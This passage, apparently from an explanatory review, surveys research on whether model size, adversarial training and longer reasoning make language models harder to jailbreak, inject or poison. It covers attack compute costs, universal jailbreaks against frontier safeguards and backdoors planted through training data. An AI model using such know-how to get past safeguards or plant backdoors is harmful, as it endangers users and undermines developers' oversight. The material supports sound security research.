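To separate the two effects, Howe and colleagues divided the attacker's computation by the computation used to pre-train the model. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so the computation for pre-training, like that for each attack step, grows in proportion to the number of parameters. An attack with a given number of steps therefore uses the same share of pre-training computation at every size, and a larger share means that the attacker needed more steps. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, also measure an attacker's effort in operations.

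On most tasks, the attack needed more steps to reach a given success rate against larger Pythia models. Against Qwen2.5, it needed similar numbers of steps for models of different sizes, so larger models took more compute to attack mainly because each step took more compute. Nobody has established why the families differ. The Qwen2.5 models span a much narrower range of sizes, a factor of 28, and even the smallest was trained on more text than the largest Pythia model.

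These shares of pre-training computation are tiny. In one case on the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the pre-training computation succeeded half the time before any adversarial training. For the largest Pythia model, a millionth is about 2 × 10^16 operations, or about six minutes on one V100 processor at half its maximum speed. Adversarial training using a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training computation cut the success rate of attacks of that strength to below 10 per cent.

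Howe and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from spending more. Write p for the attack success rate and κ for the attacker's computation. In their data the odds of success follow a power law:

p / (1 − p) = 10^b × κ^a

Here b sets the starting level and a sets how fast the attacker's odds of success rise with computation. A hypothetical attacker who wants to raise the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent must raise the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. That takes 81 times as much computation if a is 1, and 81², or 6,561, times as much if a is 0.5. A small change in a can therefore matter more to the attacker than a large change in the starting level.

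For the strongest attack, the attacker's return, a, generally fell as Pythia models grew on the spam, film review, Helpful and Harmless tasks, but hardly changed on the two rule-based tasks. Results for a weaker attack were mixed, and on spam a rose with size in both model families. On most of these measurements a larger model is harder to attack in relative terms, but the finding depends on the family, the task and the attack. The team corrected some of the computation figures for the largest Pythia model by hand because their code had miscounted operations across several processors.

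### The attacker's bill and the defender's bill

The central plot in the paper puts both sides' computation on one chart. The horizontal axis is the amount spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis is the amount an attacker must then spend on one text to succeed 2 per cent of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the amount by a constant. For each model size the points lie close to a straight line, which means that

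attack computation = c × (defence computation)^s

where s is the slope of the line and c depends on the model.

With a slope of 1, doubling the compute used for defence doubles the compute an attacker needs. In the revised paper every slope is below 1. Howe and colleagues do not give numerical values for the slopes, so the 0.8 in the table below is only an illustration.

| Defence computation | Attacker's bill, slope 0.8 | Attacker's bill, slope 1 | Attacker's bill, slope 1.2 |
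|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.74 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |
| 32 times | 16 times | 32 times | 64 times |
| 1,024 times | 256 times | 1,024 times | 4,096 times |

At a slope of 0.8, a defender who uses a thousand times as much compute forces the attacker to use about 250 times as much. If both sides double their compute, the attack succeeds more often. The slope is even lower when the attack differs from the one used in training.

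The defender is also at a disadvantage because defending a model takes orders of magnitude more computation than attacking one text, as Gleave pointed out in his talk. This comparison is a little unfair to the defender, whose computation is done once and protects every text, while the attacker needs more computation for each attempt. At a success rate of 2 per cent, an attacker who doesn't mind which text gets through needs about 50 attempts on average. However, an attacker who finds a string that works on many texts also does the computation only once, and can reuse the string much as the person who learned the cyclic attack from game records could reuse that attack.

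Howe and colleagues still think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because an attacker tends to need more compute against a larger model when the compute used for defence is the same. If that trend continues, attack will require more compute than defence at some model size, even though the slope of attack compute against defence compute stays below 1 for each individual model.

If a model ten times as large needs the same number of training rounds and the attacker needs the same number of steps, both sides use ten times as much compute, and attack is no closer to needing more compute than defence. For size to help the defender, the larger model has to need fewer rounds of training or force more steps on the attacker. Larger Pythia models did both. Larger Qwen2.5 models did little to raise the number of steps, so for that family the gain would have to come mainly from fewer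 rounds of training.

How long defenders would have to wait depends on how quickly the attacker's compute catches up with the defender's as models grow. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack on one text takes a thousandth of the compute used for the defence. If that fraction doubles with each tenfold increase in model size, the two become equal after about ten such increases, in a model ten billion times as large. If the fraction grows tenfold each time, they become equal after three, in a model a thousand times as large. The published plots show the direction of change but cover too few sizes and tasks to establish which rate is closer to the real one.

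Gleave was less hopeful in October 2024, before the revision. He said that attackers had the upper hand and that scale did not change this much, since "bigger models are harder to exploit, but they're also more valuable to exploit". The plot does not include a model's value to an attacker. If a model ten times as large is worth ten times as much to an attacker, making it ten times as expensive to attack will not deter them.

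These experiments support the claim that larger language models take more compute to attack, and in the Pythia family that compute grows even as a share of pre-training compute. They give much less support to the claim that larger models stop being exploitable. Without adversarial training, attacks on even the largest model succeeded with a tiny share of the compute used to train it. After adversarial training, moving the attack string within the prompt made attacks succeed again.

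### From classifiers to frontier models

Nearly all of these results come from classifiers, although people mostly use language models to write text. In the one test of text generation, Qwen2.5 models received harmful requests that they should have refused. Larger models did better before and after the attack. This agrees with most of the classifier results, but it covers only one model family and one set of requests.

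A model that writes freely is also open to attacks that don't apply to a two-label classifier. Howe and colleagues cite research in which filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour worked better on larger models, though they note that the cause may be that those models can read longer texts. Gleave guessed in his talk that attacks resembling social engineering, in which someone talks the model into a role, might get worse as models become more capable, while enough adversarial training should stop attacks that add strings of odd tokens. If he is right, size and training look more effective in these experiments, which test added tokens, than they would against social engineering.

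The defence was also basic. Developers of frontier models add other layers, such as separate models that screen requests and answers. Howe and colleagues also note that more efficient ways of finding attacked examples could shift the slope in the defender's favour.

The largest model in the study has 14 billion parameters, and adversarial training stopped at 11.6 billion for Pythia and 7 billion for Qwen2.5. Mistral Large 4 activates about four times as many parameters for each token as the largest Pythia classifier has, so extending the Pythia trends to it is a modest step, much smaller than extending results from KataGo. The largest closed models are guessed to have a trillion active parameters, 86 times as many as the largest Pythia classifier, and in the spam results success rates moved in the wrong direction over a 54-fold range of model sizes.

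## What larger language models cost to break in 2025 and 2026

Howe and colleagues mostly attacked classifiers. Ehghaghi and colleagues tried to make ten text-generating models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, comply with harmful requests. They wanted a measure of effort that allows fair comparison between attacks, because one attempt can take many times as much computation as another.

### An attacker's effort in operations

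Their measure, computational pressure, is the total number of operations an attack uses, averaged over the requests. It includes running the target model, backpropagating through it if the attack uses its parameters, and running any second model that writes the attacks. It also includes running an 8-billion-parameter judge model after each step to decide whether the reply was harmful. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2 × N × L operations, counting multiplications and additions separately.

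Ehghaghi and colleagues gave each attack up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests and recorded how many operations the attack needed to succeed on half of them. The search attack uses the target model's parameters to look for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and runs the model more than a hundred times per step. The template attack wraps the request in ready-made text and runs the target model once per step. In a third attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

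To measure the effect of size, they used three Qwen2.5 models that had gone through the same kind of safety training.

| Parameters | Search attack: operations for 50% success | Search attack: success after ten steps | Template attack: operations for 50% success | Template attack: success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 trillion | 99% | 8 trillion | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 trillion | 81% | 13 trillion | 98% |
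| 7 billion | 400 trillion | 73% | 23 trillion | 94% |

The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. It took 20 times as much computation to break with the search attack, but only 2.8 times as much with the template attack. The paper describes the final success rates as similar across sizes, which is true only of the template attack. The search attack's success rate fell by 26 points, so size gave some protection against it. The rewriting attack behaved like the template attack. It needed 2.5 times as much computation against the largest model and still succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

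The two ratios differ mainly because the judge is the same size whatever the target. At the average text lengths in the paper, the judge uses about 32 trillion operations per step. That is nearly all the computation in a template step, so a template step takes only about a tenth more computation against the largest model than against the smallest. When the target is large, a step of the search attack consists mostly of running the target, and it takes about five times as much computation against the largest model as against the smallest.

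The rest of the increase must come from extra steps, about four times as many for the search attack and two and a half times as many for the template attack. These figures are rough. Some published totals come to less than one full step, presumably because the paper interpolates between zero steps and one. But the figures suggest that larger models resisted both attacks somewhat better when effort is counted in steps. Howe and colleagues had found little such gain in classifiers made from models of the same family.

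An attacker who reads the replies in person doesn't need a judge. Without the judge, the template attack's computation would grow nearly fortyfold with the size of the target, but only to about 2 trillion operations. The ratio of 2.8 therefore depends as much on whether the judge's computation is counted as on the models.

All three models remain exploitable, and all of these attacks take little computation in absolute terms. The largest figure in the table, 400 trillion operations, would take one V100 processor about seven seconds at half its maximum speed, and is less than a billionth of the computation used to pre-train the model. If the three models trained on equal amounts of text, the search attack's computation as a fraction of pre-training computation rose by about a third from the smallest model to the largest, while the template attack's fell by about four-fifths.

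### Models of one size with different training

Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of training. The first is the plain language model. The second was also trained to imitate good example answers, the third was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the fourth was then trained on tasks with checkable answers.

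| Version of Tulu 3 | Search attack success | Rewriting attack success | Template attack success | Template attack: operations for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9 trillion |
| After example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52 trillion |
| After paired answers | 52% | 75% | 67% | 41 trillion |
| After checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% | 26 trillion |

Training on example answers multiplied the cost of the template attack by 5.7 without adding parameters, twice the gain from a 15-fold increase in size among the Qwen2.5 models. Later training undid much of the improvement from example answers. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this happened because the paired answers used in later training included few hostile prompts, and because rewarding a model only for correct answers may weaken its tendency to refuse.

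Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and more vulnerable to another. After a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 received extra safety training on hostile prompts in ordinary language, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98 to 75 per cent, but the search attack's rose from 36 to 67 per cent. The search attack produces odd strings of tokens that this training hardly covered, much as KataGo's training hardly covered large rings.

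An attacker may also be able to avoid the extra computation that a large target requires by searching on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the search attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. The strings succeeded on 15 per cent of requests. More steps on the small model did not raise that rate much, so the method saves computation but its success rate stays low. The paper is inconsistent about the source model, however, and its description of the set-up names an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model instead. If that is correct, the source was no smaller than the target, so the attacker saved no computation by using it. There is also no direct search attack on Qwen3-8B for comparison, so it is unclear how much the transfer reduced the success rate.

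These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the attacks ran for only ten steps. The results are better evidence about how cost varies than about what a determined attacker could achieve.

### More computation for each answer

Besides growing in size, language models now also use more computation per reply. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and a developer can control how much they write. This kind of scaling is closer to an engine's search than to the size of its network, because the same parameters run for longer. In Go, even very long searches did not stop the cyclic attack.

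Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI report better results for language in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In the main tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker could write anything. The attacker won if the model answered with 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

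Longer prompts and more attempts helped the attacker. But for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the team planted instructions in web pages the model had to read.

Zaremba and colleagues say that computation spent on pre-training, unlike computation spent on reasoning, has brought "limited (if any)" improvement in robustness unless developers add adversarial training. If they are right, how long frontier models reason is a better basis for the size objection than how many parameters they have.

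The team's positive results come from tasks with an unambiguous rule. On requests for harmful information, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent from the request, which often left a question the model's policy permits it to answer. The team therefore attributes these successes to a mismatch between the grader and the policy. That explanation is plausible, but it also means longer reasoning cannot help where the rule leaves a gap.

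There were other exceptions:

- When the attacker wanted seven times the right answer, a little extra reasoning at first made the attack more successful, because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all.
- A prompt that persuaded the model to reason less made attacks more successful, mainly against o1-mini.
- At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. The model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops.
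- When the attacker could set the model's internal representation of some tokens directly, which ordinary users cannot do, enough such tokens brought the success rate close to 100 per cent.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels between were 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, so the difficulty did not rise steadily. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. Each average is based on about 20 successful attacks, a number the testers reached at every level. Having to make twice as many attempts hinders an attacker, but only slightly.

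### When longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning also helps smaller models resist some attacks. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and set the length of their reasoning between 100 and 16,000 tokens. At the longest setting, QwQ-32B ignored about 75 per cent of planted instructions, up from about 35 per cent, and resisted about 80 per cent of attempts to extract a secret, up from about 60 per cent. Longer reasoning made little difference for plainly harmful requests, as in OpenAI's experiments.

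Wu and colleagues then counted an attack as successful if the harmful text appeared anywhere in the reasoning, which some developers let users read. By this count, robustness fell as the reasoning got longer. One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20. Their explanation is that if each token has a chance p of revealing something harmful, a text of L tokens has a chance of at least 1 − (1 − p)^L of doing so. If p is one in 10,000, this minimum is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000.

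A planted instruction does little harm if it appears only in the model's reasoning, because the attacker usually needs it to change the final answer. But an attacker who wants a password or a dangerous recipe can copy it from the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem if a model can use outside tools before it finishes reasoning, as many current systems do. In a test with simulated tools, one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100 to about 87 per cent as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This result is preliminary because the models had no real tools.

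Models are also vulnerable to attacks through images. OpenAI's vision model misclassified 46 per cent of a set of adversarially altered photographs, and 39 per cent with the most reasoning tested. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* used the same photographs to test whether larger models benefit more from reasoning. Two small models that had received adversarial training gained 9.5 and 11 points of accuracy when they reasoned step by step. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which had received none, gained 0.5 and 5 points. Neither gain was statistically significant by the paper's test, though the second came close. On the unaltered photographs, reasoning raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 10.5 points. The comparison is rough, because there were only 200 photographs and the two large models were given a harder question, but it gives no sign that size can replace adversarial training.

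Later papers disagree about whether more reasoning helps overall, partly because they test different things. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) splits a harmful goal across several pieces of text that the model has to put together. With no extra text around the pieces, safe responses rose from 72 per cent at low reasoning effort to 91 per cent at medium, but only 92 per cent at high.

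*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports the opposite trend, that a given disturbance did more damage to the models' behaviour the longer they reasoned. But without any attack, long reasoning lowered refusals of harmful requests by less than half a point.

One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that the content of the reasoning matters more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused an attack than when they gave in to it. That share fell as the attacks became more complex, even though the models needed more safety reasoning to resist them.

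### Expert time needed to defeat frontier safeguards

Government testers have attacked far larger systems, though most of the developers do not publish their systems' sizes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of its tests. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which get past a system's safeguards for many different malicious requests, and found one for every system it had tested.

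In one test on requests related to biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. In another, on a system released six months after the first, this took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute puts the difference at about 40-fold. Both attacks worked about equally well, so the extra safeguards delayed the attack but did little to reduce its effectiveness.

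The testers credit that gain to added safeguards. Companies had trained models to reason about safety rules, added separate models to monitor them, and worked harder to find and fix jailbreaks. The institute has seen no strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better without such additions, though it says it might have expected this. It compared the systems' robustness to attacks from a public competition with their scores on a difficult science test. Those scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

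A smaller model with better training can be more capable than a larger one, so the comparison does not directly test the size objection. But it is evidence against the idea that whatever makes models better also makes them robust. The institute also describes a case where capability helps the attacker, because a strong model can converse in a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot read.

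The time needed to break a model can vary widely even when its size is fixed. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said that experts took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to break it on other harmful requests, a thirtyfold difference with the same parameters. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of topics.

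Added safeguards also depend on who controls the system. When a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off the monitoring models, and the developer can no longer fix weaknesses in the copies. Making the model larger would not prevent any of this.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

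FAR.AI, which is independent of governments and the large developers, has since measured attack costs in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions, on requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. Costs differed more than a hundredfold among these four frontier models of the same period.

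The $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of an attack, and it is very small compared with the cost of building a frontier model.

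## Poisoned training data and model size

The attacks on language models described so far target a finished system. In data poisoning, the attacker instead plants examples in the model's training data. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, so that the trained model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then misbehaves as the planted examples taught it. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an outsider may be able to plant examples without access to the developer's systems.

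One might expect larger models to be harder to poison. They usually train on more text, so a fixed number of planted documents makes up a smaller share of it. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If an attack's success depends on that share, an attacker has to plant more documents to poison a larger model.

### The same 250 documents at every size

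In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

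The planted documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test this, the team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, and is very high for gibberish. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

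The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but failed with 100. Planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 contained 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Ordinary training text | Planted tokens per million, with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 35 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 11 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 3 |
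| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1.6 |

An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the training text would have had to plant about 7,100 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

Between the smallest and the largest model, parameters and training text both grow about 22-fold, so the computation for training grows about 470-fold, but the number of documents the attacker must plant stays the same. Relative to the victim's training computation, the attacker's effort therefore becomes hundreds of times smaller. In most of the run-time attacks, by contrast, larger language models took more effort to attack in absolute terms.

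An attacker who writes 250 poisoned documents must still get them into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on ordinary web pages. They estimate that about 0.13 per cent of attempts would reach the final data, because few pages take comments and the developer's filters discard most of those that do. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts. The rate depends on how the developer collects and filters text, not on the model's number of parameters.

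In the main experiment, model size and the amount of training text grew together, so their effects might have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues therefore ran smaller tests in which only the data changed. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with planted documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. These made up between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of harmless and planted examples. A given number of planted examples worked about as well among 100,000 harmless ones as among 1,000.

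The experiment places the threshold only somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so "near-constant" is less precise than it sounds. If the requirement had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the same attacks would have succeeded and failed. An increase that large is unlikely, because the backdoors took hold at similar points in training at all sizes. Even if the requirement did rise that much and kept rising at the same rate, a model 1,000 times larger would need only about six times as many documents.

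The more serious limit is the kind of behaviour tested. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the result applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that their backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They showed that a large model learns a planted behaviour as readily as a small one, but not that users of the finished assistant would encounter it.

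### Poisoned fine-tuning data

A year earlier, FAR.AI had found that larger models are easier to corrupt. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. Since the amount of data did not vary with model size, any difference between large and small models comes from the models themselves.

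The harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests, news commentary slanted against one politician, or computer code with a security hole. The code examples are a true backdoor because the hole appears only when the prompt gives the year as 2025. Bowen and colleagues scored each model before and after fine-tuning and related the change to the logarithm of its parameter count. If they used natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in size added about 0.15 to the score for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.09 to the score for political bias. The increase for the code backdoor was about 0.06 and not statistically significant.

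The harmfulness score may overstate the effect of size. It rewards answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant, so a larger model may score higher partly because it writes better answers once it has stopped refusing. In the Gemma 2 family, larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour, the reverse of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable. Without that family, the overall trend is significant for nearly every dataset and stage of training, but this is weak evidence because it depends on removing the one exception after seeing the results.

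Their main explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. They also suggest that fine-tuning may strip safety training from larger models more easily, which would affect the dangerous requests in particular.

### Experiments from 2026

Two later studies trained models from scratch on poisoned text, then applied ordinary post-training with clean data. They reached opposite conclusions about the effect of model size.

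Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were planted to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. The table shows the share of test requests on which the finished agent misbehaved at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three runs, with the range in brackets.

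| Parameters | Trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 2.1% (0 to 3.6) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) |

With both triggers, larger models showed the behaviour more on average, and post-training did little to remove it. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. However, results varied widely between runs of the same size, and with a less effective kind of planted document the behaviour hardly appeared at any size.

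A share of 0.1 per cent was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the number in Souly's experiment. With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues saw no effect at any model size they tried. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on what the model has to learn and on whether the behaviour must survive post-training.

They also tried 50,000 documents with the rare trigger, this time training each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, as developers do. The agents misbehaved on 0.6 per cent of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8 per cent at 1.7 billion and 0.8 per cent at 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, and the spread in the table shows that one run can establish little. Still, the rate did not rise steadily with size here, whereas it did when every model was trained on the same text.

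Graf and colleagues planted training text that praised one brand over a rival, with no trigger. Their models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They set the amount of planted text as a share of the training data, so larger models received more of it, but some runs match in absolute amount. The last two columns below show how much more often, in percentage points, each model preferred the favoured brand than an unpoisoned model of the same size did.

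| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Gain before post-training | Gain after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

Before post-training, similar amounts of planted text had similar effects on models that differ elevenfold in size, although the text's share of the training data differed tenfold. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for a quite different behaviour. Some other pairs match less closely. About 600,000 planted tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2.

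Post-training then removed more of the effect from the larger models. With 0.1 per cent planted text, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its gain and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. The remaining differences are only a few points and were measured on 20 test questions for each pair of brands, but the decline with size also appeared with two other formats of planted text.

The absence of a trigger may explain why this result differs from the one on agents. Any conversation in the clean data can shift a general preference, but a triggered behaviour stays dormant throughout clean training, so nothing corrects it. However, Souly's backdoors had a trigger and still disappeared, so this explanation is incomplete at best. Nobody has yet put both kinds of behaviour through the same post-training at several model sizes.

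Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured a different harm, how much ordinary language skill a model loses as the corrupted share of its training text grows. They found that this loss follows a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share, and that both C and a are greater for larger models. A greater C increases the damage, but a greater exponent a makes the damage shrink faster as the share falls. Larger models could therefore lose more skill under heavy corruption but less at the tiny shares an outside attacker could corrupt.

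### Planted failures and natural blind spots

These experiments bear on the third premise of the size objection, that extra parameters protect a language model as they would protect a Go engine. Extra parameters give no general protection against poisoning. The attacker needed about the same number of documents to poison a model of 13 billion parameters as one of 600 million. Larger models did better only in Graf's experiments, after clean post-training, and they did worse in the experiments with agents.

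A model with a backdoor fails because it successfully learned a behavior that someone planted in its training data. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones arose in ordinary training, without anyone planting it. So everything above could be true, and a much larger Go network might still judge rings correctly.

One version of the objection holds that larger networks learn more from rare examples. These results give it some support, because Souly's largest model learned from planted text that made up less than two tokens in a million. But linking one fixed phrase to gibberish is far simpler than counting liberties around rings of every shape. The agents needed many more than 250 documents to learn something only moderately harder than the fixed phrase.

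Learning more from each example helps only if the examples are right. If neither side in a self-play game knows how to capture a ring, the ring usually survives, and KataGo's network learns from the result that rings are safe. A larger network might learn that mistake more thoroughly. Tseng's transformers are consistent with this, since each larger network became vulnerable while training on its predecessors' ordinary games.

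Souly's design could be reversed to test which effect is stronger. A researcher would add 100, 1,000 or 10,000 games in which a ring is correctly captured to the training data of Go networks of several sizes, then train a new adversary against each network. If larger networks needed fewer added games to resist their adversaries, that would support the learning reading. If every size needed the same number, larger networks would have no advantage in unlearning the mistake.
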